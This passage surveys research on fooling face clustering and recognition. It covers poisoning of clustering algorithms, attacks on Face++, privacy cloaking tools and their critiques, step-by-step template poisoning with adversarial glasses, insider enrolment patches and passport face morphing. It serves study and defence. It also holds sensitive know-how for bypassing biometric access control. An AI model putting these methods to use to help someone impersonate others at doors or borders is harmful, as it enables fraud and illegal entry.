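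The researchers tested 1,600 pictures of ankle boots and shirts, pictures of aeroplanes, frogs and cars, and 1,400 newsgroup posts. They altered between 1% and 60% of the group under attack in the picture tests, and up to 30% in the text test. All three algorithms gave worse groupings as the alterations grew. They were k-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of a set number of centres; spectral clustering, which first rearranges the data by the similarities between items; and Ward's linkage, a hierarchical method that joins the groups whose merger adds least to their internal spread.

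The test with aeroplanes, frogs and cars is the closest to face clustering, because it grouped embeddings from a neural network. The embeddings gave better groups than raw pixels, but the attack still worked on them. The attack altered the embeddings directly, rather than the pictures. Cinà and colleagues show some pictures reconstructed to match the altered embeddings, but for their results they clustered the embeddings themselves.

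In a test that used Ward's linkage to group handwritten 2s and 3s, changing about 30 of the 784 pixels in a single image put 12 images into the wrong group. An earlier attack had changed 413 pixels, with the same limit on how much each could change, and misplaced only two images. In a different test, the attacker prepared alterations on one sample of clothing pictures and applied them to another. This also made the groups worse, so the attacker doesn't need to see the exact collection being grouped.

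### Does an attack on one algorithm work on another?

Attacks like this are slow because the attacker must recluster the whole collection for every attempt. *Sonic* (Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2026) uses a surrogate clustering algorithm that can update its existing groups when only a few items change. On 4,000 handwritten digits, the attack ran 27 times faster when it altered 1% of the data and 8 to 10 times faster when it altered 10%.

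The surrogate imitates HDBSCAN*, a relative of DBSCAN that adapts its distance threshold to different parts of the data. Villani and colleagues then ran other algorithms on the same altered data. They measured the damage with adjusted mutual information, which is 1 if the groups before and after the attack are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. A small change alters each feature by at most 0.2, and a large one by at most 0.5.

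| Algorithm under attack | Digits, 1% altered, small changes | Digits, 10% altered, large changes | Newsgroup posts, 5% altered, small changes | Newsgroup posts, 10% altered, large changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN* | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| DBSCAN* | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Single linkage | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Complete linkage | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Average linkage | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
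| Ward's linkage | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

DBSCAN* is a version of DBSCAN that leaves every image ungrouped unless it is a core point. The scores for DBSCAN* and single linkage are hard to interpret because they barely change with the size of the attack. The smallest attack may already have done all the damage, or these algorithms may have grouped the data badly before any attack. The paper gives scores on clean data only for HDBSCAN* and its surrogate.

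The scores for complete, average and Ward's linkage fit the calculation for Anna and Ben. Altering 1% of the digits barely affected these scores, since a few short distances don't change an average or a maximum much. The test didn't include median linkage, but it should resist such alterations for the same reason.

Part of this resistance disappears if the attacker knows which algorithm will be used. In Villani and colleagues' larger attack on the newsgroup posts, Ward's linkage scored 0.93 when they prepared the attack on the HDBSCAN* surrogate, but only 0.58 when they prepared it on Ward's linkage directly. This also explains why Cinà and colleagues could mislead Ward's linkage with one image.

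### What would have to hold for faces

None of these experiments clustered faces. They used digits, clothing, vehicles, frogs, text, apps and malware. Most of the picture and text tests had only two to four groups, whereas a photo library may contain hundreds of people. The geometry of bridging applies to any embeddings, but an attack on a face library has to meet further conditions.

The attacker must first make a picture with the desired embedding, which Biggio and colleagues call the inverse feature-mapping problem. The problem hardly arises with digits, where the pixels are the features. For faces, the attacker can use perturbation or embedding inversion, but a bridge image's embedding has to lie between those of two people, where there may be no natural face. Shmelkin and colleagues' inversion network mostly failed on the centres of large clusters. Blending just two people seems easier.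 Huang's altered photographs stayed similar to both the attacker and the target.

An added image doesn't need to have exactly the intended embedding. At a threshold of 1.07, the image halfway between Anna and Ben could be off by about 52 degrees, in a direction unrelated to either person, and still match both. At 0.72, the two images in the chain must also match each other, so each can be off by only about 22 degrees. Reconstructed faces have high pass rates, but this doesn't show that the faces are this accurate, because a verification threshold often allows an angle of more than 60 degrees.

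The picture must also get past the face detector and any filter for unclear faces. A few short links must be enough to mislead the clustering method, and the software must regroup existing photographs instead of only assigning new ones to groups.

The attacker needs a way to add pictures to the library and some idea of where the groups lie. For a bridge between two particular people, one photograph of each may be enough, since it shows roughly where that person's other photographs are. The attacker also needs the network that computes the embeddings, or a surrogate similar enough that an image halfway between two people on one is roughly halfway on the other.

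## How well do altered photographs work against face-grouping and face-search services?

Some commercial services sort an uploaded album of photographs by person. Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022), in *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models*, tested one from the Chinese company Face++ without knowing which clustering method it uses. They altered every photograph in an album before uploading it, and the service grouped the altered photographs much less accurately than the originals.

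### The attack on Face++

Chhabra and colleagues designed their attack for deep clustering models, which are neural networks that sort images into groups. For each image, the network outputs a list of probabilities, one per group, and the image goes to the group with the highest. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that changes this list as much as possible without exceeding a size limit ε:

maximise ‖M − C(x + δ)‖ while ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

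x is the image, M is the model's list of probabilities for x before the attack, and C(x + δ) is the list afterwards. The double bars mean Euclidean length. With two groups, changing the list from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) gives a distance of √(0.8² + 0.8²), or about 1.13. The attacker doesn't need to know who is in the pictures, because the formula compares only the model's output before and after the change.

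The team trained a second network, called a generator, to produce a suitable perturbation for any image in one pass. A third network classifies images as altered or original, and training penalises the generator when the third network is correct. In tests on open-source models, training the generator took between 2,150 and 11,360 rounds of queries, of 256 images each.

Face++ limits how fast users can send requests and returns only the final groups, without probabilities. Chhabra and colleagues therefore trained the generator on a surrogate, an open-source clustering model called CC. They used photographs from Extended Yale Face B, a laboratory collection of 28 people with 500 images each. They uploaded ten images per person to Face++, then the altered versions of the same images, and did this for ten random selections. On average, the service's agreement with the true grouping fell from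 about 0.97 for the original images to about 0.62 for the altered ones.

### What a score of 0.62 means

These scores are normalised mutual information (NMI), which measures how well two groupings of the same items agree:

NMI = I(Y, L) / ½[E(Y) + E(L)]

Y stands for the true identities and L for the groups the service produced. E is entropy, the average amount of information needed to say which person or group a random picture belongs to. I is mutual information, the amount of information about who is in a picture that can be gained from knowing its group. The score is 1 for a perfect grouping and 0 if the service puts every picture into one group, because knowing the group then gives no information about the person.

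For 28 people with equal numbers of pictures, E(Y) is log₂ 28, or 4.81 bits. If the service merged the people in pairs, making 14 groups, knowing the group would provide log₂ 14, or 3.81 bits, and the score would be:

3.81 / ½(4.81 + 3.81) ≈ 0.88

A score of 0.62 is about as bad as merging the 28 people into four or five groups of roughly six people each. It is also closer to chance than it looks, since dividing the 280 pictures at random into 28 groups of ten would score about 0.37. Random groups score this high because ten pictures can show at most ten of the 28 people.

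The appendix to Chhabra and colleagues' paper prints labels for 100 altered pictures of ten people. By a count of those labels, 83 of the pictures ended up in two groups. All ten pictures of one person moved together into another person's group. The damage can't have been this severe across all 280 pictures, since putting them all into two groups would score at most 0.34.

### How far the result extends

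The surrogate grouped these faces poorly. Its NMI was 0.30 before the attack and 0.14 after it, so the perturbations did more damage to Face++ than to the model they were made for. They may have exploited features that both systems use, or damaged the pictures enough to confuse any face network. The collapse into two groups slightly resembles the cluster of unrecognisable faces that Deng, Xiong and colleagues found. A comparison with random noise of the same strength would help separate these explanations, but the Face++ test didn't include one.

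Every picture in the album was altered, so the test also doesn't show whether a few altered pictures can disturb the grouping of unaltered ones, as a bridge image would. The attackers trained the surrogate on the whole collection from which they drew the 280 pictures. Chhabra and colleagues list this need to know the data as a limitation of their method, along with the resources needed to train the generator and the difficulty of choosing its settings. A family's photo library would contain more varied pictures than a laboratory collection, and possibly many more people.

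Chhabra and colleagues tested two defences, but on pictures of animals, vehicles and other objects, not on Face++. One defence, RUC, retrains a clustering model on perturbed images. On the STL-10 image collection, the attack lowered the NMI of a model with RUC from 0.78 to 0.25, and that of the best model without RUC from 0.87 to 0.14. RUC generally forced the attacker to use larger perturbations, but they were still not very noticeable.

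The other defence was an anomaly detector called SSD, which should flag images unlike the ones it was trained on. It caught an average of 12%, 19% and 12% of the altered images across three collections, with individual results ranging from under 1% to 38% depending on the collection and the clustering model attacked. For three of the six models on one collection, it caught about 5%. Its cut-off was the 95th percentile, which would normally flag about 5% of unaltered images too, so it probably did no better than chance in those cases.

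### Ulixes: keeping one's photographs out of a group

People can use similar perturbations to protect their own privacy, which is known as cloaking. Cilloni, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Ulixes*, describe a tool that alters a person's photographs so that a photo service can't group them. It reverses FaceNet's triplet loss, so that lowering the loss moves the photograph away from the person it shows:

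max(0, d(cloaked, other) − d(cloaked, original) + m)

Here d is the distance between two embeddings, "other" is usually a photograph of somebody else, and m is a margin. At each step, the tool changes the pixels by at most about one level on the 0 to 255 scale to lower this value.

The best version of Ulixes has no target face. It uses an almost identical copy of the original as "other", which pushes each photograph away from its starting point in a nearly random direction. If "other" is instead the face furthest away, all of Anna's photographs may move towards that face and form a new group there. In a test on 250 photographs of 25 people, FaceNet accepted 91% of same-person pairs before cloaking, about 40% when the target was the furthest face, and 8.4% when there was no target.

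Cilloni and colleagues tested clustering on 30 photographs each of 30 people. They cloaked a random share of the photographs, then grouped the photographs with a hierarchical method. The score is the share of photographs that show the most common person in their group, ignoring groups of one.

| Share of pictures cloaked | Score on PubFig83 | Score on FaceScrub |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.4% | 99.5% |
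| 10% | 88.5% | 90.8% |
| 50% | 56.8% | 62.1% |
| 100% | 26.1% | 29.0% |

With 10% of the pictures cloaked, the score fell by about 9 or 10 percentage points. That is roughly what would happen if nearly all the cloaked pictures ended up in the wrong groups and the other pictures stayed where they were. Cloaking therefore seems to hide the cloaked pictures without much effect on how the rest are grouped. But the cloaked pictures came from all 30 people, so the test doesn't show how well one person could hide in an album where nobody else uses the tool.

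The clustering threshold may have made mixed groups more common. Cilloni and colleagues stopped the clustering at a straight-line distance of 1.242, citing FaceNet, where Schroff and colleagues gave that number as a squared distance. Treating it as a straight-line distance links embeddings up to 77 degrees apart instead of 68.

These results also come from cloaks made for and tested on FaceNet. On LFW, cloaking reduced FaceNet's verification accuracy from 99.01% to 61.75%, where guessing would give 50%. The cloaks had little effect on two other networks, VGGFace and DeepFace, although combining cloaks from several networks helped. Cilloni and colleagues also tested a combined cloak on Face++, using a gallery of 11,000 ordinary photographs of 3,000 people. Face++ identified 96% of ordinary probes and 45% of cloaked ones. This test searched a labelled gallery, so it doesn't show how well the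 cloaks would work against Face++'s album-clustering service.

### Fawkes and LowKey: misleading a face search engine

People can cloak the photographs they post online, which a company might copy to build a face search engine. If the stored photographs have the wrong embeddings, they should not match a new picture of the person taken by a stranger or a street camera, which the person cannot cloak.

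*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) presents the best-known tool of this kind. The tool picks a person who looks very different from the user and alters each of the user's photographs to move its embedding towards that person's, while limiting the visible change. In one example, it moves the embeddings of the actress Gwyneth Paltrow's pictures towards those of the actor Patrick Dempsey. A system that learns from the altered pictures associates Paltrow's name with the wrong part of the embedding space, so it should identify a new, unaltered picture of her as someone else.

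When Fawkes made its cloaks on a network trained to resist small perturbations, it prevented recognition in 95% to 100% of tests on public face collections, even if the search system used a different network. Shan and colleagues also tested three commercial services, giving them 50 cloaked photographs of one co-author as references and then 32 uncloaked ones to identify. Cloaks made on an ordinary network protected 100% of the uncloaked photographs on Microsoft's Azure, 34% on Amazon's Rekognition and none on Face++. Cloaks made on the perturbation-resistant network protected 100% on all three.

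Fawkes works much less well if the search system also has uncloaked photographs of the person. In one test, protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of the person's pictures were uncloaked. Shan and colleagues suggest that the user open a decoy account under another name and fill it with pictures of another face, altered so that their embeddings lie close to those of the user's uncloaked pictures. The system may then match a new photograph of the user to the decoy's name. With a decoy account, protection stayed above 87% as long as fewer than 31% of the user's pictures were uncloaked.

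*LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) moves a photograph as far as possible from its original embedding, rather than towards a chosen person. It does this on four networks at once and includes face detection and alignment in the calculation. It also measures the distance after blurring the cloaked image, so that a search company can't easily remove the cloak by blurring. To limit visible changes, it subtracts a penalty for them from the total distance.

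The LowKey team tested both tools on FaceScrub, with photographs of 530 known people. For Amazon's service, they added as many as a million pictures of other people to the gallery. They cloaked every gallery picture of 100 people and searched with ordinary photographs of them. The table shows how often the right person came first or appeared among the first 50 results.

| Where the right person appeared | Gallery not cloaked | Gallery cloaked with Fawkes | Gallery cloaked with LowKey |
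|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, first result | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, first 50 results | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, first result | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

Fawkes did far worse here than in its developers' own tests, perhaps partly because the teams counted success differently. Shan and colleagues say that Amazon's service returns a match only if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Cherepanova and colleagues looked for the nearest pictures in the gallery, however similar they were. A cloak may lower a photograph's similarity below the threshold but still leave it closer to the person's new photographs than any stranger's picture is. Such a cloak would give little protection against a police search that returns a list of candidates without a threshold.

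### A published photograph cannot change

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that no cloaking tool can protect people for long. Once a company has copied a cloaked photograph, the user can't change the cloak, but the company can try again whenever a better network appears. The cloak therefore has to defeat every network that anyone might use for as long as the person's face remains recognisable. That may be many years, since a system that has photographs of someone at 20 can still recognise them at 30.

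The same problem affects photo albums. Embeddings from different networks aren't comparable, so an app that switches to a new network has to recompute the embedding of every stored picture. Each upgrade therefore exposes all the old cloaks to a network they may not mislead, even if the developer doesn't know about cloaking.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this argument on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each run, one person cloaked all of their gallery pictures, and the system compared new pictures with the nearest ones in the gallery. They averaged the results over 20 people. Cloaking worked fairly well against an older network, WebFace. The system misidentified 55% to 77% of new pictures of cloaked users, compared with 8% for everyone else.

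A company could defeat these cloaks by waiting for a newer recognition network. The original Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate only on WebFace, the network it targeted. Version 1.0, from April 2021, caused errors in 100% of searches on its target network and also worked on several older ones, but it failed against MagFace, which was published a month before it.

LowKey fooled MagFace, but it mostly failed against a version of CLIP, an image network from OpenAI, that the researchers had adapted to faces. With this network, the error rate was 16% for LowKey users, compared with about 8% overall. CLIP came out in January 2021, the same month as LowKey.

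An experiment with ordinary image classifiers showed that perturbations can lose their effect over several years. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues made perturbations that fooled four classifiers from around 2015. The share of images with the right answer among the first five guesses fell from 93% to 0%. On models they had not used to make the perturbations, the share was 36% for one from December 2015 and 86% for one from October 2020.

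A company that doesn't want to wait can train its network on cloaked images. Fawkes and LowKey are public, so the company can use them to cloak photographs of celebrities, then train the network to give the cloaked and original versions similar embeddings. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this with pictures of 265 people. The resulting network recognised other people who had cloaked their pictures as reliably as it recognised the average person. *Oriole* (2021) describes a similar method that defeats Fawkes by training the recognition network on multiply cloaked images.

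Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also trained a network to detect cloaks, using pictures of 25 people. On pictures of 20 other people, it correctly classified 99.8% as cloaked or uncloaked, for both LowKey and the strongest setting of Fawkes. A company could use such a detector to discard cloaked pictures and keep any uncloaked ones. A detector can work less well on a tool it wasn't trained on. One trained on LowKey found only 44% of Fawkes pictures, although one trained on Fawkes found nearly all LowKey pictures.

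Making a network resist cloaks could reduce its accuracy on ordinary photographs, which a company might not accept if few people use cloaks. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided this problem with a system that uses the more accurate of two networks first, and the more robust one only if the first finds no close match. Fewer than 2% of ordinary pictures needed both networks. The combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace alone on ordinary pictures and still recognised cloaked users.

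Even a perfect cloak wouldn't help most people, because their uncloaked pictures are already online. In the tests, a single uncloaked picture greatly weakened the tools. A company could also use only photographs posted before the first cloaking tools came out. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need laws against invasive face recognition, and that the tools could do harm by persuading cautious users to post photographs they would otherwise keep private.

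The tests made some things easier for the search system than they might be in practice. The pictures were correctly labelled and already aligned, and only one person at a time used a cloak. The argument also depends on who acts last. If someone alters their appearance in front of a camera, the company has to choose its system first, and that person can adapt to it.

### Replies and newer methods

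The developers of Fawkes expected to keep updating it. In an interview quoted by the University of Chicago, Wenger described a "cat-and-mouse arms race" with Microsoft's Azure. According to Behance's *How to stop AI from recognizing your face in selfies*, Azure had suddenly begun to recognise people in some cloaked pictures, and the team didn't know why. An update to Fawkes then worked against Azure again. Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023) lists the main changes, including newer ArcFace networks and a random choice of network for each cloak.

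An update to a cloaking tool can protect future photographs but not those already online. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the case of a person who had cloaked half of their pictures with the original Fawkes and half with version 1.0. On the network that version 1.0 fooled every time, the error rate was only 6%, because the system could still match new photographs with those cloaked with the original.

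The random choice of network might make it harder for a company to train against the cloaks. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that adding a secret random element to each user's cloaks could keep a company that trains on one person's cloaks from recognizing another cloaked person. They regard designing such a cloak as an open problem, and a company could still defeat it by waiting for a better network.

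Cilloni and colleagues respond that the criticism shows why tools like Ulixes are needed, since they don't depend on corrupting the reference photographs. Ulixes can hide a new picture even if the company already has ordinary pictures of the person. But a Ulixes picture also stays the same once posted, so a later network may recognise it. Cilloni and colleagues report that Ulixes withstood training on cloaked images, but they retrained only the classifiers that used FaceNet's embeddings. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran a much stronger test by retraining the network that produces the embeddings.

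Cilloni and colleagues also argue that Ulixes pictures would not be outliers, because the largest distance they measured was 1.8 and the maximum in FaceNet is 4. But on a sphere of radius one, 4 is the largest squared distance, and the largest straight-line distance is 2. If 1.8 is a straight-line distance, as their formulas imply, those embeddings were 128 degrees apart, much further than the roughly 90 degrees between two strangers, so some cloaked pictures might be easy to spot.

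FaceCloak, a newer tool presented in *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026), needs only one photograph of the user. It generates about eight synthetic pictures of the person with different expressions, lighting and poses, then calculates one perturbation, called a mask, that works on all of them. The user can add the same mask to any later photograph. The table shows how often a search failed to rank the right person first, averaged over six networks. OPOM and AdvCloak are earlier tools that need many photographs of the user, and the figures are for the best version of each.

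| Network used to make the mask | OPOM | AdvCloak | FaceCloak |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 74.2% | 79.8% | 85.4% |
| CosFace | 67.2% | 76.8% | 86.7% |
| Plain classifier (softmax) | 66.8% | 81.7% | 88.3% |

This is a clear improvement, but a search company may need only one match to find someone. If each picture has an 85.4% chance of staying hidden and the chances are independent, all of a person's 20 pictures stay hidden with probability:

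0.854²⁰ ≈ 4%

The chances are probably not independent, because some people's masks will work better than others. Using the same mask on every photograph may also be a weakness, because a company with many pictures of a FaceCloak user might be able to estimate the mask and subtract it. Shan and colleagues gave each Fawkes picture a different cloak partly to make the cloaks harder to detect and remove.

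Other 2026 studies tested commercial services, but it's hard to tell from their results how well the altered pictures would protect someone against a search. *SIDeR* (2026) compared its method with nine others on 100 images, using the confidence scores that Face++ returns for pairs of faces. *Flux-Guard* reports average scores from Face++ and Aliyun for how closely its protected pictures resemble a chosen target. Even a high score for resemblance to the target doesn't show how often a search would still find the real person.

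Companies may also be able to clean a cloaked picture before searching with it or storing it. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) describes how a diffusion model can do this by adding random noise to the picture and then removing it step by step, which tends to remove the cloak too. The paper proposes a cloak designed to survive this process.

The 2026 tests of such cleaning concern a related problem, how to stop someone from training an image generator on a person's photographs. In *Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics* (2026), protection reduced the similarity between the generated faces and the real person from 0.498 to 0.220. Cleaning the photographs with a diffusion model before training raised the similarity to 0.375, undoing more than half of the effect. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) found that two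 cleaning methods based on large image models removed most of the protection provided by every tool tested. No tool's protection survived the method that adds noise to a picture and then enlarges it.

These methods might work less well for face recognition, because regenerating a picture can also change the details that identify the person. But a company could apply them to photographs that people cloaked years ago, and could keep both the original file and a cleaned copy and search with each.

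## What happens when an altered image becomes the reference that others are matched against?

Fawkes and LowKey alter reference photographs to prevent matches, but an altered reference can also make a system accept people it should refuse. An altered reference can do more lasting harm than an altered probe, because the system compares every later probe with the reference. Someone who fools a door camera with a disguise has to wear it on each visit. If the altered image is the reference, they may be able to return without one for as long as the image stays on file, which can be years.

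### Moving a stored template step by step

Many systems store several embeddings of each user as a template. People age, grow beards and buy glasses, so some systems add new images to the template as the user logs in. Apple's Face ID can do this after a successful match, or after a failed one if the user promptly enters the correct passcode. *Biometric Backdoors*, by Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, describes how an attacker can exploit such updates. The attacker has one photograph of the user and can stand in front of the camera, but can't see or edit the template.

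Suppose the ten images in the owner's template all lie at 0 on a line and the attacker's face lies at 1.4, about the straight-line distance between two strangers. The system accepts any image within 1.0 of the template's average and adds it to the template. It rejects the attacker's bare face but accepts a disguised one at 1.0. The average of the eleven images is then about 0.09, so the system will next accept an image at 1.09, and the attacker can use a weaker disguise.

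| Submission | Position of submitted image | Template average afterwards | Furthest position now accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.17 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.32 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 1.32 | 0.39 | 1.39 |
| 6 | 1.39 | 0.45 | 1.45 |

After six submissions, the system accepts the attacker's bare face. The owner is still only 0.45 from the average, so the system accepts them too, and the owner has no reason to suspect anything.

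Some systems compare a probe with the nearest stored image instead of the average. An attacker then needs only one submission, because an image between 0.4 and 1.0 is close enough to the owner to be added to the template and close enough to the attacker for the attacker to match it afterwards. The submitted image connects the two people in the same way that a bridge image connects two clusters under single linkage.

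In Lovisotto and colleagues' version, the disguise is a pair of glasses with a coloured frame, which covers about 9% of the picture. The attacker calculates colours that move their own embedding towards the owner's, and makes a new frame for each step. The attacker doesn't know the system's exact limit, so they first practise on other people's templates to learn how strong the disguise has to be. Images chosen this way passed at least 79% of the time.

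The team tested 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims from VGGFace2, a collection of celebrity photographs. Each victim's template started with ten images. An attack counted as successful once the system accepted more than half of the photographs of the attacker without glasses. The ranges in the table cover three networks, and the attacker had full knowledge of each. The one-class support vector machine (SVM) in the last row is a classifier that learns a boundary around one user's embeddings.

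| What the system compares a probe with | Success after 1 submission | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the template | 1% to 4% | 9% to 20% | 77% to 97% |
| Nearest image in the template | 38% to 61% | 93% to 98% | 95% to 100% |
| Boundary learned by a one-class SVM | 6% to 9% | 35% to 54% | 81% to 94% |

Giving recent images more weight helps a system keep up with a changing face, but it also speeds up the attack. When the reference was an average of images, this weighting raised the attack's success rate after three submissions to between 55% and 86%.

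This test used loose thresholds. Lovisotto and colleagues set them where the false match rate equalled the false non-match rate, at 0.9% to 3.0%, whereas Apple claims a false match rate of about one in a million for Face ID. In the example on the line, lowering the limit from 1.0 to 0.7 would raise the number of submissions needed from six to 19. By then the average would have moved so far from the owner that the system would start refusing the owner. A strict threshold therefore makes the attack slower and easier to notice, at least when the system uses the average.

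Attacks succeeded much less often when the attacker prepared the glasses on a surrogate network. After ten submissions, the success rate ranged from 5% to 30%, depending on the two networks and the matching rule. Most of these attacks failed at the start because the system accepted none of the disguised images.

The system rejected the victims themselves about as often during the attack as before it. In an earlier study, where the system discarded old images as it added new ones, that rejection rate passed 40% after five added images and 90% after ten. Keeping the original images is convenient for the victims because the system still recognizes them, but it also hides the attack.

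In these experiments, the team added the glasses to photographs digitally. With real glasses, printing and lighting would make the embedding harder to control. The simulated owners also never logged in between the attacker's submissions. On a real phone, the owner's logins could add genuine images and pull the average back. The first accepted submission already unlocks the device, so the benefit of the later ones is that the attacker can return without a disguise.

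Lovisotto and colleagues also found a way to detect the attack. The added images lie in roughly the same direction from the owner's average, so the system can compare the directions of consecutive updates. This check caught more than 99% of attacks at the second submission, when the system still accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's undisguised photographs. At the same setting, it wrongly flagged 5% to 8% of the comparisons between genuine updates. Sunglasses caused the most errors, because they also shift the embedding in a consistent direction.

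The check needs at least two suspicious updates in a row to detect an attack. With the nearest-image rule, 38% to 61% of attacks succeeded after one update. An owner who logs in between the attacker's visits might also interrupt the sequence.

### One crafted image in a small classifier

In *Fishy Faces* (2018), Garofalo, Rimmer and colleagues attacked a login system in which FaceNet computes the embeddings and an SVM decides whether to accept them. They added a single crafted image to the SVM's training examples without changing FaceNet. In the most successful attacks, the authentication error rose above 50%.

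One image can matter this much because an SVM's boundary depends only on the examples nearest to it. A single well-placed image can therefore move the boundary a long way, and adding twenty images far from the boundary may not move it at all. A template average, by contrast, weights all its images equally.

According to Lovisotto and colleagues' comparison of earlier work, the attacker in this study had the considerable advantage of knowing the network and the user's template and being able to tamper directly with the training examples. So many errors would also soon annoy the system's owner, who could remove the crafted image by enrolling again. The result is better evidence of the classifier's fragility than of a way to gain lasting access.

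### Enrolling one face for several people

An attacker who controls the first reference image can alter the template at enrolment instead of moving it gradually. *UniID* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses an insider, such as an employee with access to a building. The insider enrols while wearing a printed patch, which moves the stored embedding towards those of several accomplices. The system then accepts the bare faces of both the insider and the accomplices.

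In a first test, Wu and colleagues picked one insider and ten attackers at random from LFW and computed a 25-by-25-pixel patch for the insider's cheek. They had full access to the network, a version of ArcFace with a similarity threshold of 0.24. In one example, the patch raised one attacker's similarity to the enrolled image from 0.20 to 0.43 and another's from 0.18 to 0.31. The insider's similarity fell by only about 0.1 and stayed far above the threshold.

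The team tried every combination of the ten attackers. The patch worked for 9 of the 10 single attackers, 10 of the 45 pairs and 4 of the 120 groups of three. It failed for all 848 larger groups.

If those scores are cosine similarities, the same 1/√n rule as for bridge images implies that one point in the embedding space could stay above 0.24 with up to 17 people. The limit therefore probably comes from the patch rather than the embedding space, since a small sticker on a real cheek can move an embedding only a limited distance and only in some directions.

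The full attack gets around part of this limit by using accomplices whose embeddings suit the insider's, though an insider can't always choose their accomplices. Wu and colleagues tested the attack on six networks and two commercial systems, ArcSoft and Face++. With one insider and two attackers, the highest success rate was 100% with full access to the network, and 79% when the patch had to transfer to a system the attackers couldn't inspect. With full access, the researchers could also extend the attack to more than eight users.

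The insider also has to enrol with a visible patch on their face. Wu and colleagues point out that some access-control products, including ones from HikVision and Invixium, let users upload their own enrolment photographs. If staff take the photograph, the attack depends on nobody objecting to the patch.

*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that doesn't require the accomplices' photographs. An insider enrols wearing a patch that serves as a trigger, and anyone who later wears the same patch can pass as the insider. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the network's reliance on a small subset of facial features to tell people apart. If the patch replaces those features, two people wearing it have similar embeddings. Unlike a backdoor learned in training, the attack doesn't change the network.

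One patch can therefore serve any number of people. In the paper's example, a student enrols with the patch and sells copies to others who want to enter the university. But every user has to wear the patch on every visit, so this attack lacks the advantage of working with a bare face. In tests on six networks, five commercial services and three devices, the highest success rate was 100%, as it was for devices that check for a live person in front of the camera. These are again the best results, and success may be lower in other conditions.

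### Two people on one passport

Every border gate uses a passport photograph as its reference for as long as the passport is valid. If the photograph is a morph, which blends two people's faces into one picture, it can match both of them. The traditional way to make a morph is to mark landmarks on both faces, shift them to positions in between and mix the pixels. Newer tools use generative networks. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, a NIST guide for agencies, note that such tools are widely available and need little expertise.

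In the usual scheme, an accomplice who is entitled to a passport helps a traveller who is not. The accomplice applies with a photograph that morphs their two faces together. The official compares the photograph with the accomplice, sees a good likeness and approves the application. The passport is genuine, so its security features and chip pass every test. The traveller then presents it at the border, where the gate compares their live face with the morphed photograph.

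Like the halfway bridge image between Anna and Ben, a morph midway between two strangers would be about 45 degrees from each. At InsightFace's typical thresholds, two images match if they are within 63 to 73 degrees of each other, so both people would match the morph with about 18 to 28 degrees to spare. The morph could also be closer to the accomplice, who hands in the application, and would then look more like them. At a limit of 63 degrees, it could lie 30 degrees from the accomplice and 60 from the traveller and still match both. Some of this margin is lost in practice, because live photographs vary and mixing pixels doesn't place an embedding exactly where the attacker wants it.

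Morphs work better when the two people look alike. In Deng and colleagues' ArcFace test, the nearest other person was about 67 degrees away on average, so a morph of those two could lie within about 34 degrees of each. Similarity also makes a morph harder for people to spot. Ngan and Grother say that an alert official would usually notice a blend of a man and a woman, but would find it much harder to notice one made from two people of the same sex and similar age and race. Morphs of siblings or twins are even harder to detect by eye.

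People do badly at spotting morphs even when they have both faces to compare. In a study by David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde, untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of equal blends as pictures of the fraudster, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*. Telling them about morphs beforehand improved their performance by only 10 percent. Other studies found that people who check identities for a living do no better.

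### Known cases

In September 2018, a member of a German activist group obtained a passport with a morphed photo that included the face of Federica Mogherini, then the European Union's foreign policy chief. That was a protest, but criminals have since sold passports with morphed photos. Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving* reports a Slovenian case from 2020, in which several passengers on one flight had such passports. They had all passed through automated gates before a Polish border guard caught one. The travellers wanted to claim asylum in Canada and had paid 15,000 to 30,000 euros each.

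Slovenia had found more than 40 morphing cases by 2022, and researchers had counted over 1,000 across the European Union by 2020, according to Grother, Ngan and Watson in *NIST Symposium*. But Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing* describes a survey of 20 agencies from 19 countries in which about half had never found a morph and the rest had found between one and five. People had found most of these morphs without software.

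These counts show that morphs work in practice, but they don't measure how common morphs are. A successful morph passes as an ordinary photograph, and agencies mostly learn of one when something else about the traveller raises suspicion. Ngan and Grother say the prevalence is unknown.

### Measuring how well a morph works

A morph is only useful if it matches both people. NIST therefore counts the share of morphs for which both subjects match, known as the MMPMR (mated morph presentation match rate). For a similarity threshold τ and M morphs, this is:

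MMPMR = (number of morphs with min(s₁, s₂) > τ) / M

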